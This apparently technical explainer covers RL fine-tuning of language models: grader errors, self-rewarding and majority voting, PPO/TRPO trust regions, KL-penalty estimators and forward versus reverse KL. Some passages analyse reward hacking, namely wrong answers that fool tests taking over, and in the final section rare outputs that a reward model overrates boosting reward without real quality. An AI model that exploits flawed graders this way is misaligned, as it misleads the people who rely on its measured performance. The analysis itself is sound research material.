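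A larger limitation is that the flipped verdicts were random, whereas real graders tend to make the same mistake every time. Suppose only C is correct and passes 90% of the time, while A passes 10% of the time and B, a wrong answer that the tests fail to catch, passes 95%. Youden's index starts at 0.55 because most wrong answers are A. Under exact filtering, C's share rises from 1% to 2.9% in two rounds. By then A has almost gone, nearly all the wrong answers are B, and the index is negative, so B then takes over. When errors are systematic, the index measured at the start therefore doesn't determine the outcome, because the policy moves towards whichever answer passes most often.

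### Models that grade themselves

A model that grades its own outputs is likely to make the same mistakes in grading as in writing. The approach became well known through *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Yuan and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model score its own answers, then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring ones. They reported that both its answers and its scoring improved over three rounds, which is too few to show where such a loop ends.

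Majority voting needs no scoring. The model answers a question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. Zuo and colleagues proposed such a method in 2025. If only C is correct in the three-answer example, the majority answer is A, so training rewards no correct answer and Youden's index is −0.71. An exact learner then produces only A after one round.

Average accuracy can still rise. For example, a model might give the correct answer 60% of the time on each of 60 questions, and 20% of the time on each of 40 others, where a wrong answer is more common. Training it to always give its most common answer raises average accuracy from 44% to 60%. But before training, 16 attempts per question would have found a correct answer to about 99 of the 100 questions, and afterwards they find one for only 60. This calculation assumes that training on one question doesn't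 help with another. Rad and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which rewards based on majority votes or on the model's own confidence led to a narrow set of outputs.

Self-distillation keeps an outside check on correctness but takes its detailed feedback from the model itself. The model answers a question several times, and a checker identifies the correct answers. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model, receives one of these as a demonstration. The model then trains to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the model's own outputs. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, show that the best policy for this objective is also a tilt. In place of the reward, it uses how much a demonstration raises an output's log-probability on average, so outputs that resemble common demonstrations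 gain the most.

Suppose B and C are both correct, and a demonstration doubles the teacher's relative preference for the answer it shows. The demonstration shows B 29 times out of 30. Without a KL penalty, the ratio of B to C goes from 29 to about 55. At the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, an equal reward for both answers would leave the ratio at 29.

However, GRPO without a penalty may not preserve that ratio. Rad and colleagues predict that the most common correct answer will eventually displace the other correct answers, even with a perfect grader. The policy produces B 29 times as often as C, so if each answer has its own adjustable score, B's score rises 29 times as fast. The two methods therefore differ in degree. Nicolicioiu and colleagues measured the difference on multiple-choice science questions, averaged over four subjects.

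| Model | Method | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation did better with one attempt and worse with 16. But multiple-choice questions are a weak test of useful variety, because random guessing among four options finds the right one within 16 attempts 99% of the time.

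A second task avoids this problem. A 1.7-billion-parameter model had to find a path through a graph with several valid routes, some short and some long. Self-distillation produced routes through fewer parts of the graph than GRPO did. It also failed completely on test graphs with some routes cut, which require having learned alternatives. Nicolicioiu and colleagues then gave the teacher increasingly varied sets of correct demonstrations from other models. Even with the most varied set, the trained models still used few different routes.

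## Limiting each update, and the problem of out-of-date samples

Graded samples go out of date while a policy is training on them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training made 16 updates in each round, so from the second update on, the policy in training, π, was learning from outputs that a slightly different policy, π_old, had generated.

A developer can correct for the difference by multiplying each reward by the ratio π(y)/π_old(y). The corrected estimate is right on average, but it gets noisier as the two policies move apart. Suppose π_0 generates 100 answers in the three-answer example, and a developer uses them to estimate the average reward of the altered policy π′, which is 0.30. Answer C has a ratio of 10 and accounts for a third of that reward. C is missing from 37% of such datasets, and the estimate is then near 0.20. The developer would need nearly ten times as many samples from π_0 as from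 π′ to get the same precision.

Long outputs make this much worse because the ratio of an output is the product of its tokens' ratios. Over 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.01 at each token multiplies to about 21,000, and a ratio of 0.99 multiplies to about 0.00004. Practical methods therefore use the ratio of one token at a time. This is far less noisy but introduces an error that more data cannot remove.

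### The surrogate objective

Let V(s) be the average final reward when π_old completes the output from the partial output s. Choosing token y_t turns s_t into s_(t+1), and the resulting change in V is the token's advantage:

A(s_t, y_t) = V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

Along any one output, the advantages add up to the final reward minus V at the prompt, because all the values in between cancel. V at the prompt is J(π_old), the average reward of the old policy. Averaging over outputs from π gives the performance difference identity, which Qi and colleagues credit to Kakade and Langford (2002):

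J(π) − J(π_old) = Σ_t E_π[A(s_t, y_t)]

The identity is exact, but it needs partial outputs from π, and the data contain only partial outputs from π_old. The surrogate objective uses those instead:

L(π) = Σ_t E_old[r_t × A(s_t, y_t)], where r_t = π(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t)

The ratio r_t corrects for the new policy's choice of the next token, but nothing corrects for the different partial outputs that the new policy would have reached. At π = π_old the surrogate has the same value and slope as the true improvement, so it correctly predicts the effect of a very small update.

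A two-token example shows what happens with larger updates. Suppose changing either of two tokens in a program fixes a bug, but changing both breaks the program. The reward is 0.5 with no change, 1 with one change and 0 with both. The old policy makes each change independently with probability 0.1. The update raises both probabilities by δ.

| Chance of each change after the update | δ | Surrogate gain | True gain |
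|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.055 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.56 | −0.40 |

In the old data, one change usually occurs without the other, so each looks like an improvement. The surrogate gain, 0.7δ, keeps rising as δ grows, but the true gain, 0.7δ − 1.5δ², peaks at δ = 0.23 and turns negative at 0.47.

### From TRPO to clipping

The error grows with the square of the change in general, not just in this example. Let δ be the largest TV between the two policies' next-token distributions at any partial output, T the maximum number of tokens and R_max the largest absolute reward. Qi and colleagues prove that

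J(π) − J(π_old) ≥ L(π) − 2 × R_max × T(T−1) × δ²

This bound adapts one that Schulman and colleagues derived in 2015 for trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), where later rewards count for less. The δ² comes from multiplying two effects. First, at a given partial output, the new policy's average advantage can differ from zero by an amount at most proportional to δ, because δ limits how far its choices differ from the old policy's. Second, the two policies' partial outputs at token t differ with probability at most (t−1)δ, because they can diverge at each earlier token. The product is proportional to (t−1)δ², and summing over all tokens gives the factor T(T−1).

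In the two-token example, the bound subtracts 4δ² where the actual error is 1.5δ². It therefore guarantees an improvement up to δ = 0.175.

TRPO maximises the surrogate while keeping the policy inside a trust region, a set of policies close enough to π_old for its data to predict the effect of an update. Enforcing this limit requires information about curvature, which is expensive to compute for large models. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the limit with a simple change to the objective:

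Σ_t min( r_t × A_t, clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_t )

A_t is the estimated advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end. With ε = 0.2, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative. GRPO uses the same clipping.

PPO's clip is related to TRPO through TV, which at a partial output equals half the average of |r_t − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO checks |r_t − 1| only for the one token that the old policy sampled, so it estimates this average from a single draw. The clip is also not a strict limit, because it removes only a token's own contribution to the update. Updates to other tokens can still move that token's probability further, and the clip does not move it back.

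### The bound at 4,096 tokens

The guarantee behind these methods is too loose to be useful at modern output lengths. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, consider outputs of 4,096 tokens, a per-token KL of at most 0.0001 nats and a reward between 0 and 1. Pinsker's inequality gives δ² ≤ 0.00005, so the error term is 4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001, or about 1,677, even though the average reward can't change by more than 1. The per-token KL would have to be below about 0.00000006 for the error term to fall below 1.

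The classical error bound is large partly because the argument bounds a probability by (t−1)δ, which exceeds 1 after about 140 tokens here. Capping it at 1 reduces the error bound to 114. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the accumulated KL of the earlier tokens reduces it to 35. Li and colleagues get their lowest bounds by adding an assumption about whole outputs. The bound is 8.2 if the KL between whole outputs is at most 0.01 nats, and 4.1 if TV is at most 0.005 at each token and 0.05 for whole outputs.

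It is hard to see what the resulting guarantee certifies, although Li and colleagues call it "non-vacuous". If the TV between whole outputs is at most 0.05, the average of a reward between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.05. An improvement is guaranteed only if the surrogate gain exceeds 4.1, about 80 times that maximum. For the 8.2 bound, the largest possible change is 0.07.

Qi and colleagues give another bound for long outputs, which replaces the squared term with 4 × R_max times the expected sum of the per-token TVs. This avoids the factor T². But the average of |r_t − 1| is twice the TV, so the surrogate gain is at most 2 × R_max times the same sum, and the lower bound is never positive.

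The theory is more useful as a guide to which changes carry the most risk. A change at token t affects all the T − t tokens after it, so the same TV is riskier early in an output than late. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* therefore sets stricter limits for early tokens. It also caps the average divergence so far, so a policy that has already diverged is allowed less divergence at the next token. Keeping that average at half the per-token limit would halve the error term from 1,677 to about 840, which is still too large to guarantee anything. The paper nevertheless reports more stable training and better scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, than with uniform limits.

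### Limiting probabilities instead of ratios

In a paper published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Qi and colleagues argue that PPO's ratio test blocks the wrong updates. Of the two tokens compared earlier, PPO clips the one whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. It does not clip the one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, because that ratio is just inside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2.

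The tokens that PPO clips most often matter for reasoning. When Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems, these tokens included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus". In a separate test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned substantially faster when they removed both clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but brought little gain. When they removed only the lower limit, the model improved quickly at first, but its performance then dropped as entropy collapsed.

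Their alternative, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimisation), measures the divergence between the two next-token distributions. It skips a token's update if the divergence exceeds a threshold and the update would increase it. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. The TV is then the change in the sampled token's probability. This can't exceed the true TV, but it may miss changes among the other tokens. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

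Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, point out that the two-outcome TV test is the same as clipping the ratio to a range that depends on the token:

|r_t − 1| ≤ threshold / π_old(y_t | s_t)

Qi and colleagues used a TV threshold of 0.2 in most of their large runs. At that threshold, answer C in the three-answer example could rise from 0.01 to 0.21 in one round under the mask, while PPO's clip would stop it at 0.012. A could fall from 0.70 to 0.50 under the mask and to 0.56 under the clip. The mask is much looser for rare outputs and, at this setting, slightly looser for common ones too. It would not block the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a change of only 0.19. A threshold of 0.15 would block that fall. Qi and colleagues' KL version would also block it, because the two-outcome KL is 0.18 nats and the threshold is 0.05.

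In five large comparisons on about 13,000 maths problems, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached better final scores on AIME. GRPO collapsed in one of the five settings, and CISPO, which limits the size of the ratios but never blocks an update, collapsed in another.

To study why training collapses, Qi and colleagues ran a smaller test. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should reach 100% accuracy on them. Without a trust region, the policy drifted away from its sampling policy and then collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. DPPO came close to 100%. They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. It was enough to block updates that reduced a token's probability by 0.5 or more in an output with a below-average reward,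 which made up at most 0.5% of all updates. Blocking only reductions of 0.8 or more did not prevent the collapse.

This result suggests that the practical rules work by removing a few extreme updates, because their thresholds are far too loose for the theory to apply. If every token reached a TV of 0.15, 30-token outputs from the old and new policies could differ 99% of the time.

A mask also doesn't push a token's probability back once it has moved too far. Yao and colleagues replace the mask with a smooth penalty on the squared change in probability. With a threshold of 0.2, a token that started at 0.30 and has a positive advantage gets half the usual push at 0.40, none at 0.50 and a push back at 0.55. They report more stable and efficient training than with the mask. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, varied both the divergence and the way of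 estimating it. Their best version used a KL term weighted by the token's old probability, and its average score beat standard clipping by 50% in maths and 14% in coding. This result is useful support because Yao's team and the team behind the position-dependent rule both share members with Qi's.

### Where the mismatch comes from

**Several updates per batch.** Generating outputs takes a lot of compute, so developers usually make more than one update on each batch. More reuse does not always do more harm, and its effect can be hard to predict from one setting to the next. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained a small transformer to produce sequences of eight symbols, rewarding it only if the whole sequence was correct. GRPO's final error was 4.3% with one pass over each batch, 37.6% with two, 6.3% with four and 1.1% with sixteen.

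**Asynchronous sampling.** In large systems, some machines generate outputs while others update the policy, so the outputs can come from a version several updates old. Kaddour reports that Khatri and colleagues found in 2025 that the amount of delay affected how efficiently training used computing power, but not the performance it eventually reached.

**Replayed data.** A developer can also store outputs and train on them again much later. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) decides whether to reuse a stored group of outputs by measuring how far the policy has moved on them. The measure is the log-ratio of the current and original probabilities, squared so that rises and falls don't cancel, and averaged over all the tokens. The method excludes groups over a threshold. Among the rest, it prefers groups with more room to make good tokens more likely or bad tokens less likely.

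In maths, this did better than training on a larger fresh dataset, which in turn did better than replay without the test. In a task where models answered questions by searching, the average score was 0.358, against 0.355 for plain replay, a difference that Park and Chang describe as within the noise. The gap was wider for the best of 32 attempts, at 0.488 against 0.462. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 0.374 to 0.396, though with only four attempts per question.

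Even the first update on a fresh batch is usually slightly off-policy, because developers generate outputs with one program, built for speed, and train with another. The two programs give slightly different probabilities for the same parameters. Li and colleagues trace this difference to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. The effect is usually tiny, but it can be large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. If rounding changes which subnetworks a token goes through, one program can give it a probability of 0.9 and the other about 0.001.

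PPO's clip can fail to limit such an error. Suppose the training software gives a token 900 times the probability that the sampling software gave it, and the output scored badly. The update lowers the token's probability, which counts as moving back towards the sampling policy, so PPO doesn't clip it and the ratio of 900 multiplies the update.

Because of the mismatch, it also matters which probabilities distance is measured from. Many open-source programs recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training software and build the trust region around those. In Qi and colleagues' test, a PPO variant that did this collapsed, and so did a stable version of DPPO when they made the same change to it. Training was stable with the sampling software's probabilities. Using these also avoids the recomputation, which they put at about 25% of training compute. They ran the test in a low-precision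 number format to bring out such problems, so the risk may be smaller in other set-ups.

Li and colleagues propose discarding a whole output if the KL at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. They argue that skipping single tokens leaves the two policies as far apart as before, so the bound still doesn't apply. That is correct, but as they acknowledge, discarding outputs doesn't restore the guarantee either. The bound holds only if the KL is below the threshold everywhere, in which case there is nothing to discard. Long outputs are also more likely to contain a token over the threshold, so the basic rule discards them more often.

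Their experiments give the method practical support. With an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems, PPO's clip led to a larger mismatch and worse scores than using the ratios unclipped, while discarding outputs kept training stable. The threshold for discarding was 0.05 nats, 500 times the value in their theoretical example. Training failed when this threshold was doubled, and also when a separate limit on the average KL was doubled, but it worked when the two looser limits were combined. Qi and colleagues stabilised training with a rule for single tokens, so discarding whole outputs isn't the only remedy.

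### Removing the penalty towards the sampling policy

Besides clipping, a developer can penalize the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that generated the batch. Unlike a penalty toward a fixed reference policy, this one is measured against a sampling policy that changes every round. It has no effect at the first update, when the two policies are the same, but pulls the current policy back toward the sampling policy during later updates on the same batch.

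Kaddour compared training with and without it, keeping the clip in both versions. The table shows the share of sequences with at least one mistake after training on the whole-sequence task, with eight outputs per prompt.

| Sequence length | GRPO with the penalty | GRPO without it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% |

Clipping alone was therefore a poor substitute for the penalty in this task. A related test supports this conclusion. Discarding the outputs for a prompt when they all got the same reward raised GRPO's error from 6.3% to 29.7%, even though such outputs carry no information about which is better. Kaddour's explanation is that these groups pull the policy back towards the sampling policy once other prompts have moved it.

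Kaddour's own method takes the sampling policy's probabilities for the outputs in the batch, tilts them towards higher reward, and trains the policy towards the result. Its error at length 10 was 7.4%, but over 99% when the target left out those probabilities and used only the scores. All these removals were tested on small transformers with very rare rewards. Kaddour also compared the method with GRPO on language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, but did not report removing the penalty in those models.

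### One step at a time

Every rule in this section measures distance from the latest sampling policy, which each round replaces with a newer one. In the three-answer example, if each round raises C's probability to the limit of PPO's clip, that probability grows by a fifth per round and passes one half after 22 rounds. With a mask at 0.2, it can pass one half after three rounds. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by comparison, trained for 650 rounds. Depending on how the steps add up, a run can therefore end very far from where it started without taking a single large step.

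In one run, Qi and colleagues used DPPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model against a learned reward model, and its reward rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450. But the later versions scored lower than the step-150 version on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of answer quality. The mask could not detect this decline because it compares the policy only with the version that generated the current batch.

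## Penalising distance from a fixed reference policy

To limit how far the policy moves over a whole run, developers subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the distance from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the model before reinforcement learning. If J(π) is the average reward, as before, training now maximises

J_β(π) = J(π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is reverse KL, and β sets the weight of the penalty against the reward.

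### The best policy under the penalty

The policy that maximises this objective is a reward tilt of the reference:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that π* is the maximum, take its logarithm, which is ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z, and substitute it into the KL between any policy π and π*:

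KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − J(π)/β + ln Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

β ln Z − J_β(π) = β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The right side is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states this identity for every policy that produces only outputs the reference can produce, provided Z is finite.

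The table shows the optimum for the three-answer policy, with π_0 as the reference. The last two columns are upper bounds on the KL, derived below.

| β | A | B | C | KL from π_0 | Reward gain / β | 1/(8β²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.581 | 0.397 | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.448 | 0.505 | 0.047 | 0.153 | 0.289 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.122 | 0.618 | 0.260 | 1.10 | 2.07 | 3.13 |
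| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.163 | 0.834 | 3.58 | 7.61 | 12.5 |

Further rounds don't move the policy beyond its optimum, because the formula depends only on the reference, the rewards and β. At β = 0.5, the reward minus the penalty, r − β ln(π*/π_ref), equals 0.223 for all three answers. No answer scores above average, so further training reinforces none of them. Retraining on users' picks, by contrast, moves the policy further every round. A penalised run can also go further if the developer resets the reference between rounds.

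The penalty discourages moving away from the reference policy, but it doesn't rule out any distribution that the reference covers. For any such target distribution, if the reward is β ln(target/π_ref), the optimal policy is the target.

### How far the policy can move

The reference pays no penalty, so its objective is simply its average reward. Any policy with an objective at least as high therefore satisfies

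KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ [J(π) − J(π_ref)] / β

This bound holds at any point in a run where the penalised objective is no lower than its starting value. At the optimum, the right side is exactly the sum of the reverse and forward KLs, which are 0.153 and 0.136 nats at β = 0.5.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a second bound holds at the optimum. As the strength of the tilt, t, rises from 0 to 1/β, the KL grows at a rate of t times the variance of the reward under the tilted policy. That variance can't exceed 1/4, so the KL at the optimum is at most 1/(8β²). When β is below 1/8, the first bound, 1/β, is tighter.

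A third bound applies when the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The tilt then multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor. As β approaches 0, it becomes a filter that keeps only correct outputs. The KL at the optimum is therefore at most ln(1/p) for any β, where p is the reference's success rate.

β can be very small in practice. DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001, as Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *ARMOR*. GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation but not the KL term. On a question that the policy gets right 1% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so β = 0.001 acts like β = 0.0001 on the original rewards. At that value the first bound allows 10,000 nats, which is no practical limit. The third bound is much lower but describes only the exact optimum, which a real run may not reach.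 By the identity above, a policy 100 nats away from π* gives up only 0.01 of reward at β = 0.0001.

Even a small KL leaves room for rare behaviour to become common. Suppose the reference produces some type of output with probability q, and the trained policy does so with probability a. Treating "this type" and "anything else" as two outcomes can only lower the KL, so

KL ≥ a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − q)] ≥ a ln(1/q) − ln 2

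The second step uses the fact that the entropy of two outcomes never exceeds ln 2. It follows that

a ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

At a KL of 1 nat, this bound allows a one-in-a-million behaviour to reach a probability of about 12%. Solving the first inequality exactly gives 9.5%, an increase of almost a hundred-thousandfold. These figures apply to a single prompt. An average KL of 0.01 nats over 100 prompts could come from 1 nat on one prompt and no change on the others.

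### Setting β

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) introduced the penalty to RLHF for language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They subtracted β times the log-ratio of the trained and reference policies from each output's reward. They credit the idea to Jaques and colleagues, who in 2017 trained sequence models with rewards based on music theory.

First, the penalty acts as an entropy bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) writes this out as

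−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y)

so the objective rewards both variety and outputs that the reference finds likely. The penalty also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned people's preferences. In tasks where people judged only the style of a continuation, it had a further job, because nothing else kept the text coherent and on topic. When Ziegler and colleagues used a known reward, a classifier's score for positive sentiment, allowing a larger KL brought higher reward but less natural text.

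Two runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different KLs. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β after each batch:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

If the KL from the reference policy is above the target, the penalty coefficient β rises and pulls the policy back. β can change by at most 2% per batch, so doubling it takes at least 35 batches. One of the paper's targets was 8 nats for 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token. A target also makes the scale of the reward irrelevant, whereas with a fixed β, doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β.

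Lambert reports that developers later returned to a small fixed β, and that many recipes for training on checked answers have no KL term. Two recent Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, were trained without one. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-authors found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

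### Estimating the penalty from samples

The usual estimator of the KL, the log-ratio of a sampled output, goes by the name K1. The other common estimator, K3, is

K3 = π_ref/π − 1 − ln(π_ref/π)

K1 and K3 both give the correct KL on average, because the average of π_ref/π over the policy's samples is 1. K3 is never negative and is usually less noisy. For the altered policy π′ from the first section, both average 0.191 nats, and K3 has less than a third of K1's variance.

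A correct estimate of the KL can still produce an incorrect update. Changing the policy changes both the log-ratio of each output and how often each output appears, and both affect the KL. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, where the update treats it as a fixed score, or add it to the loss, where software differentiates it. The software can't differentiate through the sampling step, so it misses the effect of changing how often each output appears. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) derives the average gradient in each case and tests all four combinations of estimator and placement on language models.

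| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct gradient of reverse KL | stable, best scores |
| K1 in the loss | zero | unstable at some values of β |
| K3 in the reward | reverse KL plus an error term | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | forward KL at each token | stable, lower scores |

The second row follows from a short calculation. The gradient of K1 is the gradient of ln π(y). Its average over the policy's samples is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the average is zero, and the penalty adds noise but no pull towards the reference. When such runs stayed stable, they performed about as well as runs with no penalty, which is consistent with the calculation.

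The reason K3 fails in the reward may be that its formula is positive whenever an output's probability has changed, in either direction. It therefore also lowers the reward of outputs that have become rarer, which makes them rarer still. An output at a tenth of its reference probability loses 6.7β in reward. With K1 it would gain 2.3β, which would help its probability recover.

GRPO uses K3 in the loss. According to Huang and colleagues, developers of reasoning models often put the penalty in the loss because putting it in the reward also discourages long responses. At β = 0.05, switching from K3 in the loss to K1 in the reward improved the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by an average of 6% on maths, its training subject, and 19% on college science. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved by 16% on maths and 4% on college science. These are relative gains, averaged over a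 few benchmarks. Adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient when the samples are on-policy, and in a smaller test both versions beat K3 in the loss.

*A Comedy of Estimators* reports that incorrect gradients have spread to widely used public libraries. Ziegler and colleagues' original method, which put the log-ratio in the reward, was correct. In the same experiments, when the samples came from a policy up to ten updates old, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised training that was unstable without a penalty. With fresh samples, though, a larger β consistently lowered the scores.

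### Forward or reverse KL

Reverse KL only lightly penalises a policy for dropping outputs. Filtering out exactly 63% of what the reference would have produced gives a reverse KL of 1 nat, whereas the forward KL is infinite. However, forward KL only lightly penalises making a rare behaviour common. At a forward KL of 1 nat, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference can reach 63%, compared with 9.5% at the same reverse KL.

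With a forward-KL penalty, the optimum is no longer an exponential tilt. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives it as

π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where the constant λ lies above the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table compares the two penalties in the three-answer example.

| Penalty | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.5 | 0.448 | 0.505 | 0.047 |
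| Forward KL | 0.5 | 0.345 | 0.282 | 0.372 |
| Reverse KL | 0.05 | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Forward KL | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.936 |

At β = 0.5, the rare answer C rises to 37% under the forward penalty. At β = 0.05, the forward penalty still keeps A and B at about 3% each, while the reverse penalty nearly removes A. For single-token answers, the forward rows also show the probabilities that training with K3 in the loss would lead to with fresh samples, so choosing an estimator can mean choosing a divergence.

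*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the reverse-KL optimum gives some probability to every output that the reference allows, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This is true in the formal sense that no such output's probability reaches zero, but at β = 0.05, answer A appears only about once in seven million samples, so it is lost in practice.

Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) present experimental evidence for forward KL in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write SQL database queries, then tested it on new queries from the training benchmark (Bird), queries from another benchmark (Spider), and maths. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within 16 attempts, except that the maths column averages six benchmarks that allowed between 8 and 64 attempts.

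| Training | Bird | Spider | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

On Bird, the two penalties preserved variety equally well. They differed on other material, and in maths the reverse-KL model did worse than the one without a penalty. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with the average of the two, gave results close to those of forward KL.

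Li and colleagues attribute the losses to reverse KL's tendency to concentrate on a few likely outputs. But their method changes more than the divergence. It applies the forward KL penalty only to problems that the original model solved in at least six of eight attempts, and no penalty to the rest. For these easy problems, it uses answers sampled from the original model before training, and it keeps a problem in the group only if a final sample is correct. This amounts to supervised training on the model's own correct answers. Results with intermediate divergences do suggest that the divergence itself has an effect, since those closer to forward KL preserved more variety on Spider.

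Other evidence favours reverse KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL on maths problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The suggested reason is that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for maths. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), also questions the idea that reverse KL must destroy old abilities. If a policy has several separate clusters of likely outputs, training can move the cluster being sampled towards the new task and leave the others in place.

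Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model without a penalty until its validation score peaked, then continued training with the peak version as the reference. Without a penalty, the score fell. Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed the fall, while β = 1 prevented it but also stopped any improvement. Raising β greatly reduced the reverse KL but had much less effect on the forward KL, which suggests that the policy was still dropping outputs that the reference would have produced.

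Huang and colleagues also blame the direction of the penalty. But their main runs used K3 in the loss, whose average gradient is that of forward KL at each token, so the direction can't be the whole explanation. They saw the same pattern with half the squared log-ratio, an estimator that follows reverse KL more closely. The source of the samples may matter more. K3 pulls strongly on a lost output, but only when the policy produces that output. An output that now appears once in a million samples will probably never be corrected. Huang and colleagues stopped the fall by adding one correct answer from the reference to every group of sampled outputs. Li and colleagues' forward-KL method also trains on samples from the reference, so both methods include outputs in the training data that the current policy has stopped producing.

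*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which pushes the policy towards a single outcome. The KL penalty only opposes that push, so it needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each output's reward by its probability. If the update treats the resulting scores as fixed, the policy moves towards producing outputs in proportion to their rewards. In the three-answer example, the probabilities would be 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and no penalty would be needed to keep B.

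*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* likewise argues that forward KL doesn't prevent a takeover. If the best strategy's reward exceeds every other strategy's by at least Δ, the others together keep at most β(1 − q)/Δ of the probability, where q is the best strategy's share under the reference. In the three-answer example, β = 0.005 guarantees C at least 99% of the probability. The argument is correct, but the other answers disappear much more slowly under forward KL than under reverse KL. Under forward KL, their share shrinks roughly in proportion to β. At β = 0.001, A and B together still keep about 0.13%, enough to appear regularly in a large batch. Under reverse KL at the same β, B is more than 10^200 times less probable than C.

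Forward KL is therefore the better choice when losing behaviour the reference policy already has would do more harm than adding behaviour it almost never shows, and reverse KL is better when the opposite is true.

### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

The bound on rare behaviour limits how probable that behaviour can become, but not how much it can add to the average reward. A learned reward model may score a few strange outputs far above their real quality. Suppose it overrates one output in a trillion by a million. Raising the total probability of such outputs to 0.1% moves the policy only 0.02 nats from the reference but adds 1,000 to the average reward. The other 99.9% of outputs stay as they were, so true quality hardly changes.

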